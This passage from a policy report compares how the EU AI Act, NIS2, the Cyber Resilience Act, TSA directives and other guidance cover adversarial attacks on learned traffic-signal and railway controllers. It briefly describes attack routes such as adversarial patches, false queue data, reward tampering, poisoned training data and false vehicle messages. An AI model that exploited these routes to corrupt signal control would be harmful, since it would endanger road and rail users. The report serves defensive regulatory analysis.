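A camera that reads lineside signals would therefore still need railway approval, which involves a safety case and an independent assessor. Until the Commission adopts railway rules on AI, the Act does not directly require the supplier to show that the camera resists adversarial patches, but an assessor could demand such evidence as part of the safety case.

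Learned dispatching may fall under neither route. The high-risk category lists road traffic but not rail traffic, and a dispatching tool outside the safety equipment may not need approval as a safety component of a railway product. The omission makes some sense because the interlocking would reject an unsafe request, but it means no specific duty applies to the model, even though a bad model could disrupt rail traffic across a whole region.

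#### The new dates

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Those for road traffic and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in products under sectoral law start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Railway equipment will not become subject to the detailed duties on that date unless new railway rules impose them. Suppliers should classify controllers using the amended definitions, because the definition of "safety component" determines which duties apply.

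#### General cybersecurity law

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that member states put into national law, applies to railway infrastructure managers, train operators, operators of intelligent transport systems and road authorities that control traffic. It exempts public bodies for which traffic management is only a minor part of their work, and this exemption may cover many small towns. Covered organisations must manage security risks, including those from suppliers. They must also give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

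The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. Its main requirements, including secure default settings and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Secure defaults would address unchanged passwords like those that let pranksters into American crosswalk buttons. The Act does not require manufacturers to show how a learned controller behaves when every login works properly but the traffic data is false.

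### Binding tests now or sector standards first

The best argument for waiting to set a test is that nobody yet knows what a good one should contain. CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and the standards for AI in safety functions and for railway cybersecurity are unfinished. A regulator who wrote a test today might choose random sensor errors because they are easy to simulate. Suppliers would then train their controllers to pass that test, and an attacker could still succeed simply by always reporting the longest possible queue.

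Industry has also argued that binding rules add little. Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress* reports that Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads testified in November 2021 that the industry had offered the government a detailed plan for cooperation and received no answer. His objection concerned general cybersecurity, but a similar one could apply to AI. TSA estimates that complying with the information duties alone takes 67 respondents 22,167 hours a year, or about 330 hours each. A small road agency might have only one person able to do that work, who may also have to repair broken detectors.

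Waiting also carries risks, because cities are buying these systems now and a signal controller can stay in its cabinet for many years. Experience before 2021 suggests that regulators cannot tell who has followed voluntary guidelines. Because of the European delay, a controller bought in 2026 could run for more than a year before any AI-specific duty applies to its category.

Some useful tests do not depend on the missing standards. A laboratory could connect a learned controller to an ordinary cabinet, feed it false queue data and check that minimum greens, maximum reds and clearance times still hold. It could then disconnect the learned software and time how long the junction takes to return to conventional control. Traffic engineers already set the limits that decide whether a product passes these tests, and a product that fails is unlikely to be acceptable under any future standard.

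A limit on the extra delay an attack may cause is much harder to set, because it depends on the junction, the traffic and the attacker's budget, and the published studies are too few and too different to support one national figure. Agencies could require suppliers to measure and publish the delay now, and set the limit once they have results from real products. This would apply mainly to software that controls signals live, and a service that only advises engineers needs a much lighter check.

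### Coverage of the entry points

In the table, a specific duty names the relevant kind of attack on AI. A general duty requires security for the systems involved without mentioning the model. The AI Act entries apply to high-risk road systems from December 2027, and the TSA entries apply only if the railway has listed the system as critical.

The reward receives the least attention, probably because most guidance was written for prediction and image recognition systems, which have no such score for an attacker to tamper with. Outside the AI Act, these documents contain little about false vehicle messages, which Feng and colleagues consider the most realistic threat to signals that use connected vehicles.

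| Point of entry | Joint guidance | US road documents | TSA directives | Transport Canada | EU AI Act | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Advice | Advice on cameras | General duty | General advice | Specific duty | General duty |
| Vehicle messages | Advice on hostile inputs | Nothing specific | Not applicable | General advice | Specific duty | General duty, roadside equipment only |
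| Training data | Advice | Nothing specific | General duty | Nothing specific | Specific duty | General duty |
| Reward | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | General duty | Nothing specific | General duty | General duty |
| Model updates | Advice | Advice on access to the controller | General duty | Nothing specific | Specific duty | General duty |
| Supplier's cloud platform | Advice, mainly on contracts | Nothing specific | General duty | General advice on suppliers | General duty | General duty |
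| Operator's screen | Advice on checking AI outputs | Nothing specific | General duty | Nothing specific | General duty | General duty |
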